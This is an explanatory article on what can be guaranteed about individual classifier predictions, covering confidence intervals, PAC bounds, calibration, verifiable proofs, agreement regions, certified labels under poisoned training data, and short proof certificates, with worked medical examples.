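# Certifying individual predictions of a classifier: what can be guaranteed beyond the average error rate

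## What does a test error rate say about a single prediction?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email, a photograph or a patient's record, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "benign" or "malignant". Most classifiers today come from supervised learning, in which a program fits the function to a training set of inputs with known labels. Developers then run the classifier on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in the fitting, and report the share of wrong predictions. This share, called the test error, is the usual evidence that a classifier works.

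A test error rate is an average over many cases, but the person acting on a prediction often has only one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a diagnostic test is in her own case and has little use for its average reliability. Researchers in machine learning and statistics have developed several kinds of certificate, which are statements about a single prediction that must hold whenever their stated assumptions hold. Some methods can issue a certificate for one input only by abstaining (returning no label) on many others.

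### An estimate of an average

The standard theory assumes that a fixed, unknown probability law, called the data distribution, generates pairs of an input and its correct label. It also assumes independent sampling, meaning that every example comes from this distribution and no example affects which one comes next. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, defines the true error of a classifier as the probability that it mislabels a new example from the distribution. The test error is an estimate of the true error, which nobody can observe directly.

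Suppose a hospital tests a classifier that labels chest X-rays as showing an enlarged heart or not, and counts 100 errors in 10,000 films. If the films are sampled independently, each has probability θ, the true error, of being mislabeled, so the number of errors in *m* films follows a binomial distribution. Hsu (2023) derives from this, in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*, that the test error has mean θ and standard deviation √(θ(1 − θ)/*m*). With θ near 1% and 10,000 films, the standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points.

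The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same calculation in reverse to find the values of θ that could plausibly have produced the observed errors. For 95% confidence, its upper end is the value of θ at which the probability of 100 or fewer errors is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of 100 or more errors is 2.5%. For the hospital, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

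The 95% means that if the hospital repeatedly drew fresh test sets, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that people commonly read it as a 95% probability that the true error lies in the one interval they have, which is a different claim and needs a Bayesian calculation. They also find the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary, but they mainly criticize the textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors. In their simulations with 100 test examples, nominal 95% intervals built that way contained the true error only 92.5% of the time. For a classifier with no observed errors, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if zero error were certain.

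According to Langford, independence is the only assumption of this model that nobody can verify, and it is easy to violate. If a hospital contributes thirty films from each patient, the errors cluster by patient, and the effective number of cases is much smaller than the number of films. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) work through a test with 10 participants, each counted once, where the accuracy is 70% and its 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%.

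The guarantee holds only before anyone draws the test examples, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Afterwards the hospital has one particular test set, which may be unrepresentative by chance, and the interval doesn't show whether it is.

All of this assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the test set. When they do not, which is called distribution shift, the theory offers no guarantee. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A classifier may also have learned to rely on a shortcut, such as annotations in the margin of a medical image, that is missing at the next hospital. Even a change in how common a disease is can remove the guarantee. In the scenarios of Baygin and colleagues, a classifier that catches 80% of ill patients and clears 90% of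 healthy ones is right in 89% of its positive labels when half the patients have the disease. When one in a thousand has it, the same classifier is right in under 1% of them.

### Forty per cent inside one per cent

Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 10,000 films came from a portable bedside machine, and that 80 of the 100 errors are on those films. The error rate on portable films is then 40%. The other 9,800 films contain 20 errors, a rate of about 0.2%. The average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of the films, is the overall error rate: 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2% ≈ 1%.

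The Clopper–Pearson intervals for the two groups are roughly 33% to 47% and 0.1% to 0.3%. Both lie well outside the overall interval of 0.8% to 1.2% because that interval is for the average across both groups. A doctor who relies on the 1% figure underestimates the risk of error by a factor of forty when reading a portable film and overestimates it about fivefold when reading any other film. Testing a million films would narrow the interval around 1%, but it would not help her if she still looked only at the total, because the error rate on portable films would still be 40%.

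Groups like this exist in real data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts and used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 clusters. Most clusters had an accuracy of around 90%, but some fell below 60%, and splitting the same images by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal these weaknesses. In a second dataset, of skin lesions, one cluster of 738 images had an accuracy of 5%. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have labelled roughly 700 benign ones as malignant. The clustering took the classifier's outputs into account, so it may partly have grouped these false alarms together.

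If 1% of patients have a disease, a rule that labels everyone healthy has a test error of 1%, the same as the hospital's classifier, but it is wrong about every ill patient. This is an extreme case, and it requires no clustering. Baygin and colleagues use this rule to show that accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracy on ill patients and the accuracy on healthy ones, with weights set by how common the disease is. In the X-ray example, a doctor can see that a film came from a portable machine before she knows the diagnosis, and can trust the label less. Here she cannot know in advance whether a patient is ill, because she is using the classifier to find that out.

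The 40% is itself an average over 200 films. We could divide those films further, by age or image quality, but the groups would soon be too small to give a reliable rate. Zhao and Ermon (2021), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, describe a medical service whose predictions are accurate for 70% of patients. They could be accurate for Alice and not for Bob, or the other way round. Estimating a probability from frequencies requires several identical cases, and no two patients are identical.

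### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory provides guarantees about classifiers without using a test set. Its best-known results are PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds. In a simple one, the learner searches a set of labelling rules, called the hypothesis class, and we assume that some rule in the class labels every input correctly, which is called realizability. The learner picks any rule that fits all *m* training examples.

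The proof is short. Take a rule whose true error is above ε. The chance that it labels *m* independent examples all correctly is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). If the class holds *N* rules, the chance that any rule this bad survives the training data is at most *N*·e^(−ε*m*). Setting that equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

With a million rules, 10,000 training examples and δ = 5%, ε is about 0.17%. So with probability at least 95%, the learned rule has a true error of at most 0.17%.

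In that sentence, the 95% is a probability over the training sets the learner might have received, and the 0.17% is a probability over future inputs. Neither is specific to the input at hand, so a learned rule could be wrong on every member of a group making up one input in 600 and still satisfy the bound. Even for a classifier with no errors in 10,000 test examples, Langford's bound is 0.03% at the same confidence, so the classifier could still fail on every member of a group making up about one input in 3,300.

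Linusson and Johansson (2014), in *conformal prediction*, give the example of a drug candidate, compound X, that a classifier has labelled non-toxic. A PAC bound applies to the model as a whole, so it is the same whether compound X is easy or hard to classify. Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and Lechner (2021), in *Pointwise Confidence scores with provable guarantees*, construct a problem in which easy and hard inputs differ as much as possible. Half of all inputs come from a small region where every point must share one label, so a single labelled example determines all the other labels there. The other half are so far apart that the label of one gives no information about the label of another. For training sets of moderate size, every learner has some distribution of this kind on which its expected error is at least one in eight. Yet a learner that has seen one example from the small region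 can be certain of the label for half of all inputs.

The problem is worse for the large neural networks now in common use. Grote and colleagues note that these networks have hypothesis classes so rich that the classical bounds become uninformative, so the test set is the main source of a usable error estimate.

### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, as when annotators make mistakes or two patients have indistinguishable films but different diagnoses. No rule that sees only the film can be right about both patients. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's ignorance of the distribution. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" may be exactly as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but a dictionary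 can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

When labels are noisy, nobody can prove that a particular label is correct, so a certificate can at best guarantee an accurate probability. If the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge instead, the classifier can abstain, or its developers can collect more data.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when only one feature is recorded but separate cleanly when a second is added. The appendix to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, accordingly treats aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible only while the formulation of the problem stays fixed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division itself is contradictory and proposes a replacement.

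Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to prove that this definition conflicts with the field's standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. Inputs come in two kinds. All the training data are of the first kind, and their labels are coin flips. Every input of the second kind has the same label, fixed by a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. None of the uncertainty about that label is noise, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. A million more training examples of the first kind would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single labelled example of the second kind would remove it.

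Similarly, if a hospital's training set contained no portable films, adding more films from the fixed machine might not help the classifier with portable ones. A common way to detect this kind of gap is to train several networks and see whether they disagree. Young proves that under some training regimes the disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty does not change, so agreement among networks is not enough evidence that they have learned the relevant patterns.

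### Why a 99% score is not a guarantee

Most neural classifiers return a number along with the label, and it looks like a probability for the single case. The network first computes a raw value *z* for each label. The softmax function then converts these into scores by taking the exponential of each value and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

score of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

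The scores are positive and add up to 1 whatever the raw values are, even if the network was trained on meaningless labels. Raw values of 4, 1 and 0 for three labels give the first label a score of 94%. Doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises it to 99.7%. Doubling the raw values on every input changes no predicted label, so the test error stays the same. One therefore cannot infer from a good error rate that the scores mean anything.

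Ideally, a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among the cases given probability *p*, a share *p* turn out positive. For a classifier with many labels, "positive" means that the predicted label is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They found that the networks of the time were far too confident. They offered the plausible explanation that training rewards a high score for the right label, so a network that already gets nearly every training example right can still improve on its training objective by pushing the scores up. For one network, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard"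 and "stone wall", with scores of 83% and 88%.

Classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older image classifiers with more recent ones and found the recent ones underconfident on ordinary test images. One of these, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap between score and accuracy of 9.4 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw values by one constant, cut the gap to 1.6 points. But the constant is fitted to familiar data, and on badly corrupted images the correction left another recent model, EVA, worse calibrated than before. Networks can also be overconfident on inputs far from their training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work that traces this to the piecewise linear functions inside most networks.

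Even perfect calibration only describes averages. If the hospital's classifier gives every one of the 10,000 films a score of 99%, it is perfectly calibrated on them, since 99% of its labels are right. But on the portable films, which also get a score of 99%, only 60% of its labels are right. A second classifier that makes the same errors but gives 60% to portable films and 99.8% to the rest is much more useful, yet it is no better calibrated than the first.

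The check also assumes the recorded labels are correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) observes that standard calibration methods assume a single label per example, though expert annotators may disagree on the label.

### Five meanings of "guaranteed"

People use "guaranteed" for several different claims about a single prediction. Some methods prove that the label is correct or stable. Others return a set of labels instead of one, called a prediction set, or bound the selective error, which is the error rate among the answers a classifier gives when it is allowed to abstain. Still others identify known examples that resemble the new one. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether a good average record is by itself a reason to believe a particular output.

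| What the guarantee covers | What is random | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The label is correct | Nothing, once the training data are fixed | Realizability, and correct training labels |
| The label would stay the same under small changes to the input | Nothing, or only random sampling inside the method | The changes that matter are of the stated type and size; the label may still be wrong |
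| The true label lies in the returned set with a stated average frequency | The new case and the examples used to tune the method | Exchangeability: any ordering of those examples and the new case is equally likely |
| Issued answers have a bounded error rate | The sample behind the bound, and the future cases | Independent sampling, with no distribution shift |
| Similar past cases had this label | Nothing, as a record of the past; the new label, if one extends the record to it | For the extension, that inputs close together on the chosen measure tend to share a label |

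## When can a prediction be proved correct?

For some tasks, a program can check an output against a formal definition, so nobody has to trust the model that produced it. Mathematics is the clearest case. In a proof language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true. The check covers only the formal statement, so a reader still has to make sure that this statement expresses the intended claim.

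### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to other questions with a definite answer. In its example, a student named Bob asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can infer little from that about this answer. It would help him more if the model also supplied a proof that he could check with a simple program, called a verifier. The verifier may question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects the answer.

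A verifier needs two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that for every input, some prover can get the correct answer accepted. Soundness means that for every input and every wrong answer, no prover, however powerful, has more than a small probability *s* of getting that answer accepted. This probability comes only from random choices made during the exchange with the prover. The soundness guarantee does not depend on how the model was trained or where the inputs come from, so it still holds under distribution shift.

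The rate at which a model proves its answers is again an average over inputs. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers, then at least a share β − *s* of all its answers are correct.

Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. The proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is a pair of whole numbers, such as −1 and 3, for which −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer such as 3 has no proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. Since no wrong answer has a proof, the soundness error *s* is exactly zero.

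A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained only to give answers was right for 99.8% of pairs but gave no proofs. After training on proofs as well, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof raised this to 78.3%. The best method added intermediate steps of the calculation to the training proofs. That model proved 96.0% of its answers and got 98.6% right, so about 2.6% were correct but unproved. The verifier rejected all the wrong answers.

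Training language models with rewards from a verifier has since become common. But a user gets the guarantee only if the verifier also checks the answer to her question.

In principle, interactive proofs can cover every yes-or-no question that a computer can decide with a reasonable amount of memory. But someone has to write a verifier for each task and prove it sound, and current training methods also need a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are trained networks, which removes the manual work, but then soundness no longer follows from inspecting a short program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person as the verifier, so its guarantees have to allow for a verifier who sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

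A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a prediction came from a particular model, but not that the prediction is correct. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a client sends a query to a server she does not trust, and the server proves that it ran the agreed model. If the hospital's classifier mislabels a film, such a proof only confirms that the wrong label came from that classifier.

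### The agreement region

Nobody can write a verifier that checks from a photograph of a skin lesion whether "malignant" is the right label. A biopsy may determine the label, but it also makes the prediction unnecessary. For labels like this, a proof has to start from labelled examples. Examples alone can't prove the label of a new input, because for either label there is some function that fits all the examples and gives the new input that label. The proof therefore also needs an assumption about the true rule, usually realizability, which means that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class.

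Suppose a laboratory measures one substance in the blood, and everyone at or above some cutoff has a disease and no one below it does. The hypothesis class consists of all possible cutoffs. In the training data, the healthy patients have values up to 3.1 and the ill patients have values from 4.6 upwards. A cutoff of 3.1 or less would mislabel a healthy patient, and a cutoff above 4.6 would mislabel an ill one, so the true cutoff is above 3.1 and at most 4.6.

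A new patient with a value of 5 must be ill, because every cutoff in that range classifies her as ill. Likewise, a patient with a value of 2 must be healthy. For a value of 4, a cutoff of 3.5 gives "ill" and a cutoff of 4.5 gives "healthy", and both cutoffs fit the data perfectly. An ordinary classifier might put its cutoff in the middle of the range, at 3.85, and label the patient ill. That label may well be right, but the data do not prove it, so a method that issues only proved labels has to abstain.

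The same reasoning works for any hypothesis class. A rule in the class is consistent if it matches every training label. The agreement region is the set of inputs on which all consistent rules give the same label. If realizability holds and the training labels are correct, the true rule is one of the consistent rules, so the label they share is the true label. Outside the agreement region, at least two consistent rules disagree and either could be the true rule, so no method can prove a label there from the same premises.

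Once the training data are fixed, the statement that the patient with a value of 5 is ill involves no probability. Chance affects only how many inputs remain undecided. A new patient falls in the gap only if, among her and the *m* training patients, she has the lowest value of all the ill patients or the highest of all the healthy ones. At most two of these *m* + 1 people meet that condition. If all of them come independently from the same population, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new patient is undecided is at most 2/(*m* + 1). With 999 training patients, this bound is 0.2%.

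### Allowing for wrong labels

One wrong label can make this proof invalid. Suppose the true cutoff is 4.7, but a clerk records a healthy patient with a value of 4.6 as ill. A healthy patient with a value of 4.65 would then be "proved" ill. If we assume that at most *b* of the training labels are wrong, we can protect against this by keeping every rule that makes at most *b* mistakes on the training data.

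A cutoff that labels a value *x* as healthy also labels every value below *x* as healthy, so it mislabels every training patient at or below *x* whose record says "ill". If we assume that at most *b* training labels are wrong, a cutoff that mislabels more than *b* patients cannot be the true one. Suppose the lowest values among the patients recorded as ill are 4.6, 4.8 and 5.1, and we allow for two wrong labels. All three values lie below 5.2, so the data prove that a patient at 5.2 is ill. Only two lie below 5.0, and a cutoff of 5.05 is still possible if both of those labels are wrong, so the method abstains at 5.0. Each additional wrong label we allow for widens the undecided gap by about one training example on each side.

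### From "I don't know" to poisoned data

The idea of answering only when all candidate rules agree goes back to Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988). Their learner produces a program with three possible outputs: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if the program says "yes" only for positive inputs and "no" only for negative ones. A learner whose program always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require the learner to be useful. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, the program answers "I don't know" for at most a fraction ε of inputs.

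Rivest and Sloan use the tax definition of a dependent as their running example. It combines income, age, family relationship and student status. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule of this general kind from examples alone, so they let a teacher break the rule into simple parts and teach them one at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples and answers only when they all agree. A rare case, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, may then get "I don't know" instead of a wrong answer.

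Keeping every candidate can take far more data than picking one. With 1,000 candidate rules and 95% confidence, the PAC bound from the previous section requires about 990 examples to guarantee that every surviving rule has a true error of at most 1%. That is enough for an ordinary learner, which uses only one of these rules. But the surviving rules may be wrong about different inputs, so 1,000 rules with 1% error each could leave every input undecided. To guarantee by this argument that at most 1% of inputs are undecided, every surviving rule would need an error of at most 0.001%, which takes about 990,000 examples. Cutoffs need far fewer examples because their errors all overlap around the true cutoff.

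In the early 2010s, El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the same problem as perfect selective classification, where "perfect" means that the selective error is zero. Like Rivest and Sloan, they assumed noiseless training data. (Classifiers that abstain below a threshold tuned on held-out data promise only a low selective error.)

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) extends this work to training data that an attacker has tampered with. For instance, a company might plant fake reviews so that a recommendation engine favours its product. The attacker may know the test input in advance and aim all the changes at it. For each input, a robustly-reliable learner returns a label and a number η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule is in the hypothesis class and the attacker has changed at most a share η of the training examples. Earlier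 methods certified only that the attacker could not have changed the prediction, which can hold even when the prediction is wrong, as with a classifier that always answers "negative".

To find η for an input *x*, the learner looks for the rule with the fewest training mistakes among those that label *x* positive, and then does the same among those that label it negative. It returns the label whose best rule makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the best rule for the other label makes *k* mistakes on the *m* training examples. That rule can be the true one only if the attacker changed at least *k* examples, so η = (*k* − 1)/*m*. For the patient at 5.2, *k* is 3. An ordinary training algorithm can do this search if it always finds the rule with the fewest mistakes. The learner adds *m* + 1 copies of *x* with the desired label to the training set, so that a rule that gets *x* wrong makes more mistakes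 than any rule could make on the original *m* examples. However, the learner has to be retrained for every new input.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better. Suppose two rules disagree about *x* and about 2% of the training inputs, and the attacker can change 1% of the data. The attacker relabels half of the training examples they disagree on to fit the false rule. Either rule could then have produced the training set with 1% of the data changed, so the data don't determine which label of *x* is right. A learner can therefore withstand every attack of size η only on inputs where the true rule agrees with all rules that differ from it on at most 2η of the clean data.

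How many inputs this covers depends on the hypothesis class. A linear separator multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and labels the input by the sign of the sum. For separators whose boundary passes through the centre of a ball, and inputs spread evenly over that ball, the share of undecided inputs is at most π√*d* · (2η + ε), where *d* is the number of features and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. With nine features, 1% poisoned data (η = 0.01) and ε = 0.1%, the bound is about 20%, so the learner can prove its label for over 80% of inputs. With the same η and ε, the bound exceeds 100% above about 230 features, so it guarantees nothing for even a small photograph, which has thousands of pixels.

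No efficient method is known in general for finding the linear separator with the fewest mistakes. Balcan and colleagues give a fast algorithm for inputs from a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. It finds one separator with a small error and labels only inputs far enough from its boundary. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the undecided share again grows like √*d* · η. This speed weakens the guarantee, which now also depends on the distribution of the inputs and holds with high probability over the training data instead of with certainty.

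The agreement region can also reduce labelling costs, because an example doesn't need an expert label if all the remaining rules already agree on it. Balcan and colleagues show that a learner can request labels only for disputed examples and still prove as many predictions correct as the optimal method, even if the attacker anticipates its requests.

### How short can a proof be?

A doctor will not go through 10,000 training examples to check a proof. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) studies how few of them are enough. A subset of the training data is a certificate for a new input's label if every rule in the hypothesis class that makes at most *b* mistakes on the subset gives the input that label. For a cutoff rule with no wrong labels, one example is enough, so the ill patient at 4.6 proves that everyone above 4.6 is ill.

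Linear separators need more examples, but not many. Suppose that there are two features, the boundary passes through the origin, and all the training labels are correct. The training example (2, 1) is positive and (−1, −3) is negative. Every separator consistent with these labels gives (2, 1) a positive total and (−1, −3) a negative one, so it also gives (1, 3), the mirror image of (−1, −3), a positive total. A new input, (4, 7), equals (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 3), so its total is the total for (2, 1) plus twice the total for (1, 3). Both are positive, so the new input must be positive too. The doctor can check this by hand without knowing anything about the classifier or the rest of the training data.

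We replace each negative example by its mirror image through the origin. A new input is then provably positive exactly when it is a sum of the resulting points and the positive examples with non-negative weights. Otherwise, some separating hyperplane fits all the training data but labels the input negative. Carathéodory's theorem states that any such sum can be written with at most *d* of the points, where *d* is the number of features. So with 20 features, 20 training examples are enough to prove any label that the full data can prove, even if there are millions of examples. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, the number is *d* + 1.

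The number *d* is also the VC dimension of these separators, the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension governs how much data a learner needs for a low average error, but Blum and colleagues show that it does not govern the length of certificates. Consider a batch of 1,000 parts with exactly one defective part. Each rule in the hypothesis class marks one part as defective and the other 999 as sound. The VC dimension of this class is 1, because no rule can mark two parts as defective. Suppose an inspector has tested 999 parts and found them all sound. The last part must then be defective, but the proof needs all 999 results, because any part left out could be the defective one instead. For *n* parts, the certificate has *n* − 1 examples.

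The hollow star number determines the length of a certificate. A hollow star is a list of labelled inputs that no rule in the class fits completely, but removing any one item leaves a list that some rule does fit. The hollow star number *s*₀ is the number of items in the longest such list. Blum and colleagues prove that if the training labels are correct, *s*₀ − 1 examples are always enough for a certificate, and that some cases need that many.

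To prove that they suffice, we take the smallest certificate for the label of *x* and add *x* with the opposite label. No rule fits this longer list, because every rule that fits the certificate gives *x* its certified label. If we remove *x*, the true rule fits what is left. If we remove any other example, some rule fits the rest, since otherwise the certificate would still work without that example and would not be the smallest. So the list is a hollow star and has at most *s*₀ items. One of them is *x*, so the certificate has at most *s*₀ − 1 examples.

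For cutoffs, the longest hollow star is a pair in which an ill patient has a lower value than a healthy one, so *s*₀ is 2 and one example is enough. For separators through the origin, *s*₀ is *d* + 1, and for the batch of parts it is *n*.

Certificates need more examples when up to *b* labels may be wrong. If the training set is a large enough random sample, (*b* + 1)(*s*₀ − 1) examples suffice, as long as clean data would eventually determine the label of *x*. These examples combine *b* + 1 separate certificates. A rule that makes at most *b* mistakes across all of them must make none on at least one, and that one determines the label. For cutoffs, this gives the *b* + 1 ill patients from the earlier example. When the training set is arbitrary, the exact number of examples needed is unknown even for linear separators, and the upper and lower bounds are far apart. Blum and colleagues leave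 open whether a single wrong label can raise this number from about *d* to about *d*².

### How much data a proof needs

A certificate can be short and still require a great deal of data, because the training set must contain the right examples. Blum and colleagues measure this with the certificate coefficient ε*ₓ* of an input *x*, which is the smallest share of all inputs (strictly, the infimum) that a rule in the class can mislabel if it mislabels *x*. When the coefficient is large, every rule that is wrong about *x* is also wrong about many other inputs, so the training data will soon rule it out. This takes more data when the coefficient is tiny, because some rule is then wrong about *x* and almost nothing else.

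For a cutoff rule and an ill patient, the coefficient is the share of patients whose values lie between the true cutoff and hers. One training patient in that range is enough to prove her label. If the coefficient is 1%, the chance that none of *m* training patients falls there is 0.99^*m*, which drops below 5% at about 300 patients. For someone closer to the cutoff, with a coefficient of 0.01%, it takes about 30,000.

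For a general class with VC dimension *d*, Blum and colleagues prove that a sample of size

*m* = O( (*b* + *d* log(1/ε*ₓ*) + log(1/δ)) / ε*ₓ* )

is enough to prove the label of *x* with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. The O hides a constant factor. They also show that no general bound can improve on this by more than a constant, since for each of the three terms there are cases that require that many examples.

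The same sample is enough to prove the labels of all inputs with a coefficient of at least ε*ₓ* at once. This is why the example with 1,000 candidate rules has two such different sample sizes. After 990 examples, probably no rule with a true error above 1% survives, in which case every input with a coefficient above 1% has a proved label. The other 989,000 or so examples are needed only for inputs with smaller coefficients, which may be rare or may make up most of the population.

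Nobody can calculate the coefficient in advance, because it depends on the true rule and the distribution of inputs. This does not weaken the certificate, because we can check directly whether all the remaining rules agree on *x* once we have the training data.

The coefficient can be very small even for inputs that look easy. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, the inputs are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, and all are positive. The new input *x* lies halfway between the centre and the surface. A separator can still cut off a cap of the ball containing *x*, and the cap's share of the volume shrinks exponentially as *d* grows. The general bound therefore requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with *d*.

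The certificate can stay short in this example. If we keep only the training points within a distance of ½ from *x*, any separator that mislabels *x* also mislabels at least half of the points we kept, so a number of them proportional to *b* + *d* is enough. But only about one point in 2^*d* is that close to *x*, or about one in a million with 20 features. It is also unclear how to choose which points to keep without knowing the distribution, and Blum and colleagues list this as an open problem.

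### When the true rule is not in the class

All of these proofs depend on realizability, which the training data cannot confirm. Suppose that a disease raises a blood value to between 4 and 9, and that a harmless condition raises it above 9. If the training data contain no value above 8, a cutoff rule fits every example, and the method "proves" that a patient with a value of 12 is ill, although she is healthy. The proof follows logically from the assumption that some cutoff classifies every patient correctly, but that assumption is false here, and the output does not show this.

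Training data can show that realizability fails. If the training set contained several healthy patients with values above 9, no cutoff would fit it. But once we allow for *b* wrong labels, we may count a few such patients as errors and not notice the failure. Realizability also fails whenever the labels are noisy in the sense of the previous section, since no rule can then be right about every patient.

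Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for classes in which no rule is perfect. The learner can be wrong about an input only if every low-error rule in the class is also wrong about it. This doesn't help the patient with a value of 12, because if values above 9 are rare, every low-error cutoff labels her as ill whether or not she is.

A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule. Suppose we allow every rule that labels one interval of values as ill. If the ill patients in the training data range from 4.6 to 8, all consistent rules still agree on that range, but they disagree above 8, so the method correctly abstains at 12. However, it also abstains at 8.3. If we allow two intervals, a second interval could fit between any two neighbouring healthy patients, or a gap between any two neighbouring ill ones, so the method decides only values that appear in the training data.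 The same is true for the class of all functions.

Large neural networks are close to that extreme, since they can fit almost any set of labels. Blum and Saless (2025) note in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that a robustly-reliable learner must abstain whenever two classifiers with no training errors disagree about an input. If the class of classifiers is very flexible, such a disagreement exists for almost every input.

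### Limiting complexity instead of the class

Blum and Saless address this problem by measuring how complex, or unnatural, each rule is. Given an input *x* and a limit *b* on the number of corrupted examples, their learner finds the simplest rule that makes at most *b* mistakes and returns its label for *x* and its complexity, *c*_low. It then finds the simplest such rule that gives *x* a different label and returns its complexity, *c*_high. The returned label is correct if at most *b* examples are corrupted and the true rule's complexity is less than *c*_high. If *c*_high is no larger than *c*_low, the learner abstains.

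For a single measured value, one natural measure is how many times a rule switches between "healthy" and "ill" as the value increases. A cutoff switches once and an interval switches twice. Suppose again that the healthy patients have values up to 3.1, the ill ones have values from 4.6 to 8, and no labels are wrong. The hypothesis class now contains every possible rule.

| Blood value | Fewest switches if "ill" | Fewest switches if "healthy" | What the learner can guarantee |
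|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing, so it abstains |
| 6.0 (between two ill training patients) | 1 | 3 | "Ill", if the true rule switches at most twice |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | "Ill", if the true rule switches only once |

The older method would have to abstain on all three patients, because for each patient, some possible rule fits the data and gives the other label. The new method shows how complex the true rule would have to be to make each prediction wrong. A doctor who knows about the harmless condition above 9 can accept the label at 6.0 and reject the one at 12. Blum and Saless prove that, for any limit on complexity, no other learner with the same kind of guarantee can certify more inputs than this one.

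The method still needs an assumption that the data cannot confirm. The rules with at most two switches form a hypothesis class, and the label at 6.0 is guaranteed only if the true rule belongs to it. But the user no longer has to choose one class before seeing the data, and each prediction comes with its own minimal assumption.

Computing *c*_high can also take a lot of computation, because the general algorithm solves a new optimisation problem for every input. Blum and Saless give faster algorithms for some special cases, including one-dimensional rules with few switches. For a deep network, computing *c*_high would mean searching all the networks that fit the data for the simplest one that gives the other label.

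The guarantee also depends on the measure of complexity. Blum and Saless consider a measure under which a rule is more complex the closer its boundary comes to the input in question. Any rule that fits the data and labels a patient at 8.3 healthy must have a boundary between 8 and 8.3, so her label "ill" is guaranteed if the nearest true boundary is more than 0.3 away. For a patient at 12, the guarantee requires a distance of more than 4. Counting switches gives both patients the same guarantee, since one more switch is enough to label either one healthy. If the true rule is the interval from 4 to 9, the distance measure separates the two patients correctly. The nearest boundary is 0.7 away from 8.3, so the guarantee applies and the label is right. It is only 3 away from 12, so the guarantee does not cover that patient's label, which is wrong. With several features, however, the distance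 depends on how one scales each feature, and the training data do not determine the right scale.

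## What does a robustness certificate prove about a prediction?

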